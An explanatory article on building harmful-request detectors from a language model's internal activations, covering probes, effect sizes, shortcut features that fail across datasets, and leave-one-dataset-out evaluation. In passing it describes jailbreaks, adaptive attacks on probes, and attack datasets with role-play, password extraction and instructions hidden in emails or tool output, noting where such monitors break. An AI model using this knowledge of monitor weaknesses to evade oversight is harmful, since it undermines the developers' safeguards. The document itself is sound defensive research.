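# Choosing internal features for harmful-request detectors that hold up across data sources

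## What a detector built on internal features does, and what it means for a feature to generalise

A harmful-request detector is a program that runs alongside a language model and checks whether a prompt asks for help with something dangerous, such as making a nerve agent or breaking into a company's network. Developers also train the models to refuse such requests, but that training isn't reliable enough on its own because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers anyway.

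A detector can work from the text of the prompt, much as a spam filter does, or from the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the prompt. Choosing which numbers to use is hard because a mid-sized model computes well over a hundred thousand per word, and some that separate harmful from harmless prompts well in one collection of examples are useless in another.

### From a prompt to a flag

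The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream. An activation is any number or vector that the model computes internally. The entries of the residual stream are activations, and so are the outputs of the attention heads, the small units inside each layer that carry information from one token to another.

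In the simplest design, the detector reads the activations at one layer and one token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a layer from the middle of Google's model. Detectors often read the last token of the prompt because, in these models, only its vector can draw on the whole prompt. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, a detector from Intuit, read the last token at a range of layers and found that this worked better than averaging over all tokens in three of the four settings they compared.

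Averaging works less well on long prompts, where pages of harmless text can outweigh one dangerous sentence. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of requests about biological weapons, addresses this by scoring every token, taking a moving average of the scores and keeping its highest value. The plain average did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier in the study, but the moving average did better than a classifier more than three times that size.

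From the activations the detector takes its features. A feature is one measurable internal quantity, and it can be any of the following:

- a single coordinate of the activation vector;
- the output of one attention head;
- a projection, meaning how far the activation vector lies along some chosen direction, for instance the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one;
- a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the activation vector as a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero.

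Researchers use SAEs in the hope that each non-zero entry will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a mention of explosives, though the entries may not do so reliably.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, then turns the features into a score. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The score is σ(w·x + b), where x holds the features, w the weights, b the constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts w and b so that harmful training prompts score near 1 and benign ones near 0. Other small classifiers also work. For example, Azov and colleagues find the training prompts whose activations are closest to the new prompt's and use the share that are malicious as the score.

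Finally, the detector flags the request if its score exceeds a threshold. The developer decides whether flagged requests are blocked, passed to a slower and better classifier, or logged for a person to review.

### Why developers use activations

The main reason to use a probe instead of a separate classifier model is that it needs less computation. A separate classifier has to process the whole prompt a second time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% more computation. A probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it uses, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. They assume an overhead of 0.1% for their simplest probes, but call this figure illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model.

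*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation a probe adds to an open model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. It assumes the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take roughly 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. Even if the layer counts were off by a factor of two, the probe would still need far less computation.

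The system monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange (the prompt together with the reply so far), and exchanges above its threshold are sent to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two models' scores, with 0.55 of the weight on the probe. In a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic, which ended on January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The probe can flag far more traffic than the full system because a flag from the probe alone only leads to a check by the classifier.

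That probe reads every layer, and its designers found that it performed worse with fewer. This is a fair argument against selecting features at all. But they tested it on jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, close to what they had trained it for, so the result is weak evidence about how it would perform on prompts from quite different sources.

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. Kramár and colleagues' best probes roughly matched language-model classifiers with a small fraction of the compute, and their work informed the probes that now detect cyber misuse in Gemini. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for the same purpose and warned that blocking traffic in real time would impede some legitimate security research. The announcement gives no error rates. All of these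 accounts come from developers describing their own systems, but they do establish that the method is in use.

A model can also assess its own conversation without a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic appends a short instruction after Claude's reply and has Claude write a brief safety assessment. This saves computation for a similar reason, since the model's stored intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, so they aren't quite the share of real misuse caught. The method doesn't block anything by itself, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations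 that may involve harmful activity* points out.

### Measuring how well a feature separates the classes

Separation means how far a feature's values differ between harmful and benign prompts. One measure is the effect size d:

d = (harmful mean − benign mean) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within each class, so d = 1 means the two averages are one pooled standard deviation apart. A negative d means the feature's average is higher on benign prompts.

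The other common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both classes follow normal curves with the same variance σ², the two measures are interchangeable. The gap between a random harmful value and a random benign one is then itself normal, with mean dσ and variance 2σ², and the chance that this gap is positive is

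AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. So d = 1 gives 0.76, and d = 2.5 gives 0.96.

An AUROC of 0.96 sounds excellent. Whether it is good enough depends on the false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the detector flags at its chosen threshold. Nearly all real traffic is benign. If 1,000 prompts in a million are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, ten for every harmful prompt that exists. The same normal curves show how much a feature catches once the threshold is strict enough to be usable:

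| d | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 57% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compute a version of AUROC on a logarithmic scale that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, instead of relying on ordinary AUROC.

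Real features often break the assumption of normal distributions with equal variance. An SAE unit that is zero on most prompts is not normally distributed, so it is safer to compute its AUROC directly, by comparing pairs of prompts, than to convert it from d.

### Three meanings of "it generalises"

So far we have assumed a single pool of prompts, but in practice prompts come from several sources. A source is a set of prompts gathered in one way, with its own style, topics and labelling, such as attack requests written by security experts or ordinary coding questions from a commercial product. Source shift is the change in the distribution of prompts between the sources a detector was built on and a new source it is applied to.

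People say that a feature "generalises" across sources when they may mean any of three things, each more demanding than the one before.

**The separation has the same sign.** In every source, the feature is higher on average for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. A feature that flips sign will push the detector the wrong way in at least one source. Having the same sign is still a weak requirement, because a feature with d = 2.5 in one source and d = 0.2 in another meets it, although its AUROC drops from 0.96 to 0.56.

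**The separation has the same size.** Here d is equal in every source, up to measurement error, so under the normal assumption the feature ranks prompts equally well in each one. But d only compares a source's harmful prompts with benign prompts from the same source, so it doesn't show where either group sits on the feature's scale.

A feature can generalise in the sense that a single threshold gives the same false-positive rate and catches the same share of harmful prompts in every source. A deployed detector needs something close to this, because the source of a prompt is usually unknown.

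Equal size does not guarantee a common threshold. Take a feature with a standard deviation of 1 and, in source A, a benign mean of 0 and a harmful mean of 2.5. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the benign prompts. In source B every value is higher by 1, perhaps because the prompts are longer. The effect size is still 2.5 and AUROC is still 0.96, yet the same threshold now flags about 9% of benign prompts. Nobody looking only at d or AUROC would notice. The implication does hold in the other direction, at least for equal-variance normal scores, since

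d = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) + Φ⁻¹(share of harmful prompts caught)

and two sources with the same error rates at one threshold must therefore have the same d.

Azov and colleagues offer some evidence that a detector's ranking of prompts can carry over to a new setting even when its threshold does not. They applied their detector's settings to Gemma-4-E2B-it, a language model they had not used to choose those settings, and refitted the reference examples there. Recalibrating only the threshold then raised F1 on text (a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms) from 0.62 to 0.79. A change of data source may have a different effect from this change of model. Their false-positive results are more relevant to a change of source. They chose thresholds to keep false positives at or below 0.1% on their validation data, but one version of the detector had a rate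 of 0.5% on text from the test collections. The test set held only about 1,000 benign examples in all, so the 0.5% reflects a handful of prompts and may be partly due to chance.

An invariant feature has the same relation to harmfulness in every source considered, but no one can check whether this holds in sources that haven't been collected yet. A shortcut feature predicts the label in some sources, but only because of how those sources were built.

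### Two other reasons why results change

Resampling noise can make a feature's d differ between two sources even when its true value is the same in both, because each estimate comes from a limited number of prompts. With n harmful and n benign prompts, the standard error of d is roughly √(2/n + d²/4n). For d = 1 and n = 100 that comes to 0.15, so a d of 1.0 in one such source and 0.8 in another is not evidence of source shift. At n = 10,000 the error falls to 0.015. Collecting more prompts from the same source reduces the noise but not the source shift, so a very large dataset can give a precise estimate of d that is misleading about other sources. Training also adds some randomness, which is partly why Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points.

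Source shift brings new prompts that nobody chose to beat the detector, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for the few prompts on which it fails. Good average performance over many sources is little protection against that search. The red-teamers (people whom a developer asks to attack its system) whose prompts went into the 2025 test data for Anthropic's probes didn't know about the probes and had no access to them. Cunningham and colleagues say that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked.

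Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours directly attacking the later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. This is a strong result for a probe and a fine-tuned classifier working together, but it doesn't show how well the probe would have done alone. Less encouragingly, Kramár and colleagues found that the techniques that helped their probes handle source shift did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

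## Why features selected on a single source fail on the next

Keeping the features with the largest effect size d between harmful and benign prompts tends to select shortcut features if all the prompts come from one source. The two classes in a collection often differ in phrasing, length or vocabulary as well as in content, and those differences can separate the classes better than the harm itself does.

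### An example with two features

Suppose a developer has two candidate features and, eventually, three sources. Feature A tracks harmful content and has d = 1 in every source. Feature B tracks phrasing. In source 1 the harmful and benign prompts have very different phrasing, so B has d = 2.5. In source 2 the phrasing is the same in both classes and d = 0. In source 3 the association runs the other way and d = −1. These are the AUROCs:

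| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B alone | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe on A and B, fitted on source 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The first two rows are calculated from AUROC = Φ(d/√2). A developer who has only source 1 will rank feature B first. With 100 prompts per class, the standard error of B's d is about 0.19, so its d of 2.5 reflects a real difference between the classes, though not a difference in harmfulness.

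Giving both features to a probe doesn't solve the problem. Assume that within each class A and B are independent and have variance 1. The best linear score then weights each feature by the difference between its harmful and benign means, which here equals its d. On source 1 that gives

s = A + 2.5B

This score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 2.5²) ≈ 2.69 in every source. To get its d, add A's d to 2.5 times B's d and divide by 2.69:

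- source 1: (1 + 6.25)/2.69 = 2.69, an AUROC of 0.97;
- source 2: (1 + 0)/2.69 = 0.37, an AUROC of 0.60;
- source 3: (1 − 2.5)/2.69 = −0.56, an AUROC of 0.35.

The probe does worse than A alone on both new sources, and worse than guessing on source 3. Any weight on B would have hurt on source 2, because if B has weight w relative to A, the score's d there is 1/√(1 + w²), which is below 1 unless w is zero. The developer gets almost no warning, since adding A to B improves the source 1 result by only 0.01.

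The probe's performance drops more at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 64% of harmful prompts in source 1, but only about 2.5% in source 2 and 0.2% in source 3, even if benign scores don't change. Feature A catches 9% in every source, which is too few for a useful detector. But nine independent features like A would together have d = 3 and an AUROC of 0.98 in all three sources, so it's worth looking for modest features that work across sources.

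### Prompts written by different people

Real features can behave like B. Researchers often take harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and benign prompts from a general instruction collection, so different people wrote the two classes for different purposes. Two common choices are AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy".

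Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that looks only at the final punctuation separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two other sets of harmful prompts, have no final punctuation, so the same classifier would score about 0.5 at telling them from Alpaca. A detector that reads the last token is especially prone to relying on punctuation, because in AdvBench that token is the full stop.

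Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything. That is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but differences in length, tone or vocabulary are harder to remove, and no one can be sure they have found them all.

### Sources with only one class

Some sources contain only harmful prompts or only benign ones, so anything that identifies the source also predicts the label. Suppose a training set combines two all-harmful and two all-benign sources of equal size. One feature is 1 on every prompt from the first harmful source, perhaps because they all open with the same role-play formula, and 0 on everything else. Compared with a random benign prompt, half of the harmful prompts score higher and the other half tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. That is almost as good as feature A, even though this feature only detects one dataset's template. Computing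 d within each source wouldn't expose the problem, because d needs both classes and each source has only one.

Datasets often contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can predict the label by recognizing the source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts and merged two very similar ones. Of the resulting 17, six were entirely malicious, five were entirely benign and six were mixed. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The activations therefore contain plenty of information about the source for a probe to exploit.

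Single-class sources cause only part of the problem. Fomin's probes scored 8 to 16.5 AUROC points lower on datasets absent from training, depending on the model, and the gap was still 12.5 points across five mixed datasets, which contain both harmful and benign prompts. Even in a mixed dataset, the harmful and benign prompts can come from different authors.

The same confound can arise when researchers alter the prompts of one class. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that reads the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B. They encoded the harmful prompts with base64, rot13 or a Caesar cipher, which all make text look like gibberish, and left the benign prompts in plain English. The detector reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89, so it appeared to recognise harm through the encoding.

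When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the detector's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89. A character-entropy statistic, which uses no language model and can't detect meaning, scored 0.997 to 1.000 on the same comparison and 0.513 when neither class was encoded. When they encoded both classes, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.51, 0.50 and 0.52 for the three encodings, and the averages for four other models were 0.50 to 0.51. The earlier scores therefore measured whether a prompt was encoded. A researcher who had encoded only the harmful class would have wrongly concluded that the detector could recognize harmful requests in encoded text. The detector can still be useful on plain text, where it scored 0.985 on held-out prompts from its training source.

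### Trigger words and instruction format

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what probes pick up from ordinary text. It appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a peer-reviewed venue for language research. The study used at most 500 prompts from each of seven harmful datasets (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, ForbiddenQuestions, BeaverTailsEval, StrongReject and MaliciousInstruct) and four benign ones. Of the benign datasets, Alpaca and Dolly contain instructions, while SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions contain factual questions.

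The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. It read the last token at the last layer of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was consistently above 98% when training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets.

They then trained on Alpaca plus one harmful dataset and tested on three unseen ones. The results for two of the seven models are typical:

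| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, same sources | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

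Across all seven models, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful sets, and larger models did no better.

Most of these figures reflect a score that ranks prompts poorly, not just a badly placed threshold. Accuracy on one test set can't distinguish the two, because each set contains a single class and the probe keeps its original threshold, but comparing harmful and harmless sets can. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 20.8% of the harmless Dolly prompts and only 16.5% of the harmful HarmBench ones. Under the equal-variance normal formula from the previous section, the published accuracies imply AUROCs against Dolly of roughly 0.23 to 0.73, excluding the one case where the probe caught nothing.

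Grammatical form may explain much of this, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that directly. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval consist largely of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that classifies questions as harmful and instructions as benign would do very well in training but miss almost all of HarmBench.

To test whether the datasets require more than word counts, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the same dataset pairs. This classifier counts how often each word, or short run of words, occurs in each class and combines those frequencies as if the words were independent. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so high accuracy on these pairs isn't evidence that a probe has found harmfulness. The result doesn't prove that the probes use the same words, since two classifiers can do well on an easy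 task for different reasons.

In the rewriting experiments, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each harmful prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should classify the rewritten prompts as benign, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful. With the harmful content gone, the remaining phrasing must have been enough to trigger the probes.

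GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping the innocent meaning but changing the instructional phrasing. The share that the probes correctly passed rose sharply:

| Model | Harmful dataset | Original, flagged | Cleaned, passed | Cleaned and reworded, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

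XSTest is a collection whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" In a separate test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe prompts, so both vocabulary and format affect their results.

Changing the classifier or the layer didn't help. Logistic regression and a small neural network also got only 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts right. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94% to 98% accuracy on the training sources and failed on AdvBench much as deeper probes did.

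The rewriting tests have two weaknesses. GPT-4o was told to replace harmful words with innocent ones that sound or look similar, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some cleaned prompts are probably odd text that resembles neither class. The rewording test also lacks a counterpart in which GPT-4o rewords the *harmful* prompts. If GPT-4o's style makes any prompt look benign, the recovery would happen even if the probe did not detect harm.

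### High scores from an untrained model

If vocabulary and format are enough to separate two datasets, an untrained model's activations should separate them too. In a research report posted online, Maruyama and Pace tested this on 39 publicly released checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. For each checkpoint, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and of benign prompts from Alpaca, and used the direction from the benign average to the harmful one as a detector. The AUROC on held-out prompts was about 0.9 even near initialisation, when the weights are still close to random.

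The likely reason is that a random network still gives each token its own vector. If "steal" occurs in one class and "recipe" in the other, the class averages will differ, even though the network hasn't learned what either word means. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories of harm. It stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, so the rewriting had left some other cue in place.

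Maruyama and Pace also used the rewritten prompts from *False Sense of Security*. When distinguishing harmful originals from their cleaned versions, AUROC was near chance for the untrained model and rose during training. When distinguishing the originals from versions that were both cleaned and reworded, early scores were high again because the rewording made the two classes differ in style.

The rise on the cleaned pairs qualifies what Wang and colleagues found. They measured which side of a fixed threshold each prompt falls on. A probe can place a harmless rewrite above its threshold and still score the harmful original higher, so a probe that flags most of the rewrites is strongly affected by format but may still respond to meaning. A developer can also use the untrained model as a quick baseline. If a detector built on it does nearly as well as one built on the trained model, the prompts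 are so easy to classify that they can't show which features track harm.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) roughly measures how much probes detect beyond a prompt's wording. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, and always tested them on types of prompt held out from training. The probes beat the best of several text-only classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from Alpaca and OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. These probes therefore use information beyond vocabulary, but part of that information is still whether a prompt seems harmful.

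### Winners by chance

Ranking thousands of features on a few prompts makes some useless features look good by chance, even if the prompts were collected properly. With n prompts per class, the measured d of a useless feature has a standard error of √(2/n). Among 4,096 independent useless features, about the number of coordinates in one layer of a mid-sized model, the highest measured d will typically be about 3.6 standard errors above zero.

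| Prompts per class | Standard error of d | Best of 4,096 useless features | Apparent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | d ≈ 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.14 | d ≈ 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | d ≈ 0.05 | 0.51 |

With 25 prompts per class, the useless feature that scores best by chance looks as good as feature A. More candidates make this worse, but slowly. For a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 units, the size Fomin used, the multiplier would rise from 3.6 to about 4.4 if the units behaved like independent normal variables. Real features are correlated, which reduces the effective number of draws.

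Testing on fresh prompts from the same source will identify a feature that scored well by chance, because its d will fall back towards zero, but it won't identify a shortcut like feature B, whose d will be 2.5 again.

Even an arbitrary feature can have a true AUROC far from 0.5. Llorente-Saguer scored prompts along one random direction in each of 12 models and got AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.74. He flipped any direction that scored below 0.5, which biases the AUROCs upward, but with 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts the sampling error is only about 0.015, so most of these separations are real. The classes evidently differ in so many ways that a random direction picks up some of them.

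### A direction that carried over

Llorente-Saguer's main result points the other way from *False Sense of Security*. He fitted a direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and chose the layer with another 50 of each. The fitting starts from the difference between the class averages and adjusts the direction to maximise a smoothed version of AUROC. He then tested it on three collections that had played no part in the fitting: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the safe prompts of XSTest. These are the average AUROCs over 12 models, nearly all with about a billion parameters or fewer:

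| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (new prompts, same source) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The worst result for any single model on an unseen harmful set was 0.941. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported a collapse, even though both studies used HarmBench as an unseen source and Alpaca as benign training data.

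One difference is that Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both consist of instructions, and removed the punctuation that distinguished them. His direction therefore couldn't rely on telling questions from instructions, as the Wang probes could. His unseen harmful prompts also resemble his training prompts, since all are short, cleanly formatted English requests. He says he hasn't tested disguised requests, other languages or more varied styles.

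The studies also measure different things. AUROC is unaffected if all the scores from a new source shift by the same amount, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the threshold from training. Llorente-Saguer reports that the direction catches 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, but he set that threshold on the evaluation prompts themselves, and more than half of the harmful ones came from AdvBench. The drop in AUROC also matters more than it seems to. If the scores are normally distributed, a drop from 0.992 to 0.961 means that the gap between harmful and harmless scores (d) falls from 3.4 to 2.5 standard deviations, and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 86% to 57%.

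The choice of token probably doesn't explain the gap. For the results above, Llorente-Saguer took each coordinate's highest value across all the prompt's tokens, while Wang and colleagues used the last token. But when he tried the last token on four of the models, the average AUROC was 0.972 on plain prompts and 0.993 on prompts wrapped in the model's chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends.

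Every AUROC is higher in the XSTest column than in the Alpaca column, even though XSTest's safe prompts are full of alarming words and should be harder to tell from harmful ones. The direction may ignore alarming words, or sentence form may be helping the detector, since many XSTest prompts are short questions and the harmful prompts are instructions. Testing on matched pairs, which hold topic and wording fixed while the requested action changes, would distinguish these explanations.

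## Assembling sources and measuring the loss on an unseen one

A developer can estimate how well a detector will do on a new source by training it on all but one of the available sources and testing it on the one left out. Repeating this for each source is called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. The estimate is only as good as the choice of sources, and it is misleading if the held-out source influences any decision about the detector, including which features it uses.

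### Choosing and pairing sources

Sources should differ in topic and in how people wrote and gathered the prompts. Three collections of short English commands amount to roughly one source. Fomin's benchmark is more varied. Its malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, role-play jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. Its benign prompts include everyday instructions and company email.

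Sources that contain both harmful and benign prompts are the most useful, because the same collection process produced both classes. If a source has only harmful prompts, the developer should pair it with benign prompts of the same form, matching commands with commands, questions with questions, and emails carrying hidden instructions with ordinary emails. The pair then counts as one source, so when the developer holds it out, both halves should be removed from the training data.

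Some evidence for pairing comes from a different problem, detecting from a model's activations whether it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that, at every layer examined, a standard probe classified more than 94% of real-use requests as tests when they were written in benchmark format. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context did learn to tell tests from real use. Harmfulness may be harder to separate from form, but the same confound made probes classify questions as harmful and commands as benign.

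### Removing near-duplicates

If the same prompt appears in two sources, holding out one of them leaves a copy in training. Fomin looked for such copies by comparing text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and activations. He reported an exact-duplicate rate of 10.5% across datasets, and all the duplicates were benign prompts shared between benign-only datasets.

Fomin writes that LODO eliminates the leakage from this overlap, but it can't do so for copies that sit in two different datasets. Those copies inflate the LODO result on benign sources. He also says that removing them would, if anything, widen the gap between LODO and ordinary testing, which does follow.

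Near-duplicates within a source can also affect which settings a developer chooses when splitting the training data. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared splitting prompt by prompt with keeping each cluster of near-duplicates on one side of the split. Keeping clusters together changed the chosen layer or regularisation strength (how strongly training penalises large weights) in 10 of 20 cases, but the effect on the score was small, with no change moving the AUROC by more than 0.0032.

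### Holding out one source at a time

With the sources assembled and cleaned, the procedure is as follows.

1. Set aside one source, along with any benign prompts paired with it.
2. Using only the remaining sources, compute the scaling constants, select the features, and choose the layer, token, regularisation strength and threshold.
3. Train the probe on the remaining sources with those choices.
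4. Score the held-out source once and record the results.
5. Return that source to the pool and repeat with the next.

Step 2 needs its own test data for comparing settings. The usual solution is nested cross-validation, which splits the training data again. Barnard (2026) does this in *RobustModelMaker*, a software framework for scientific datasets, and also fits the scaling, feature selection and filling-in of missing values on training data only. She aims to predict performance on new data from the same distribution, so her inner splits are random. For source shift, the inner splits should also leave out whole sources, because random splits would put every source on both sides and so favour settings that exploit shortcuts.

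This takes more computation. With 17 sources and seven candidate settings, the inner rounds require 17 × 16 × 7 = 1,904 probes, and the final round requires another 17. That is manageable for logistic regression, which Fomin says takes minutes per probe, but could be impractical for a large fine-tuned classifier.

Each round may select different features, so LODO evaluates the selection procedure rather than a fixed list of features. The developer then runs the same procedure on all the sources to build the detector. Coefficient retention uses the same rounds to measure how much each feature's weight depends on any single source.

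### How early selection leaks the held-out source

If features are selected once, on all the data, and LODO is then run on the probe alone, the selection has already used the held-out source's labels, even though the probe never trains on that source.

Suppose there are five sources and all 4,096 candidate features are shortcuts. A feature's true d in each source is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. We therefore can't predict a feature's d in the fifth source from its d in the other four, and a fair test should give an AUROC of about 0.5 on average.

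The developer ranks features by their mean d over all five sources. These means have a standard deviation of 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.22, and the highest of the 4,096 is about 3.6 standard deviations above zero, at 0.8. Since the ranking weights the five sources equally, the top feature's expected d in the "held-out" source is also 0.8.

The leak gets much worse when the detector combines features. The top 100 features average about 2.35 standard deviations above zero, or d ≈ 0.525 each. If they are independent with variance 1 within each class, the class means of their sum differ by 52.5 and the sum has a within-class standard deviation of 10, which gives d = 5.25.

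| Detector | AUROC on the held-out source, selecting on all five | Selecting on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the best 100 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |

Collecting more prompts wouldn't reduce the inflation, because these are true values of d with no sampling error. Adding sources reduces it slowly, and with 17 sources the sum of the best 100 features would still have an apparent AUROC of about 0.98. The inflation will usually be smaller with real features, because they are correlated and some of them do track harm.

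Choosing a layer or token by its LODO result is a milder version of the same mistake. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token on Llama-3.1-8B, and LODO accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. For that model he reports the final layer, at 81.8%, rather than the best combination. For the other models he selected the layer and token by LODO accuracy, so those scores are probably a little too high. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives the same warning about one of its own analyses, in which probes were chosen using results already observed on matched requests.

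Scaling can leak information about the unseen source even without using labels. In the earlier example, a feature's values were all higher by 1 in source B, which raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 9%. If the developer subtracts each source's own mean before testing, the measured rate falls back to 1%. A deployed detector can't make this correction because it isn't told which source a prompt comes from.

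### The size of the loss

*When Benchmarks Lie*, which Fomin posted in February 2026 and later revised, provides the main LODO results. Its 17 sources contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token of the user's message.

The comparison is with five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every source is then on both sides of the split. These are the AUROCs:

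| Model | Cross-validation | LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These are the gaps of 8 to 16.5 points mentioned earlier, although the rounded scores for the smallest model imply nearly 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random benign one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22. The datasets' official test sets did not reveal this loss. Their prompts come from the same sources as the training data, and the AUROC on them was 0.997.

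Cross-validation also didn't help in choosing a model, because all four scores were nearly equal and the model with the lowest one came second under LODO. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem either. A partial run on Llama-3.3-70B had a LODO AUROC of 0.910, almost the same as the 8B model's.

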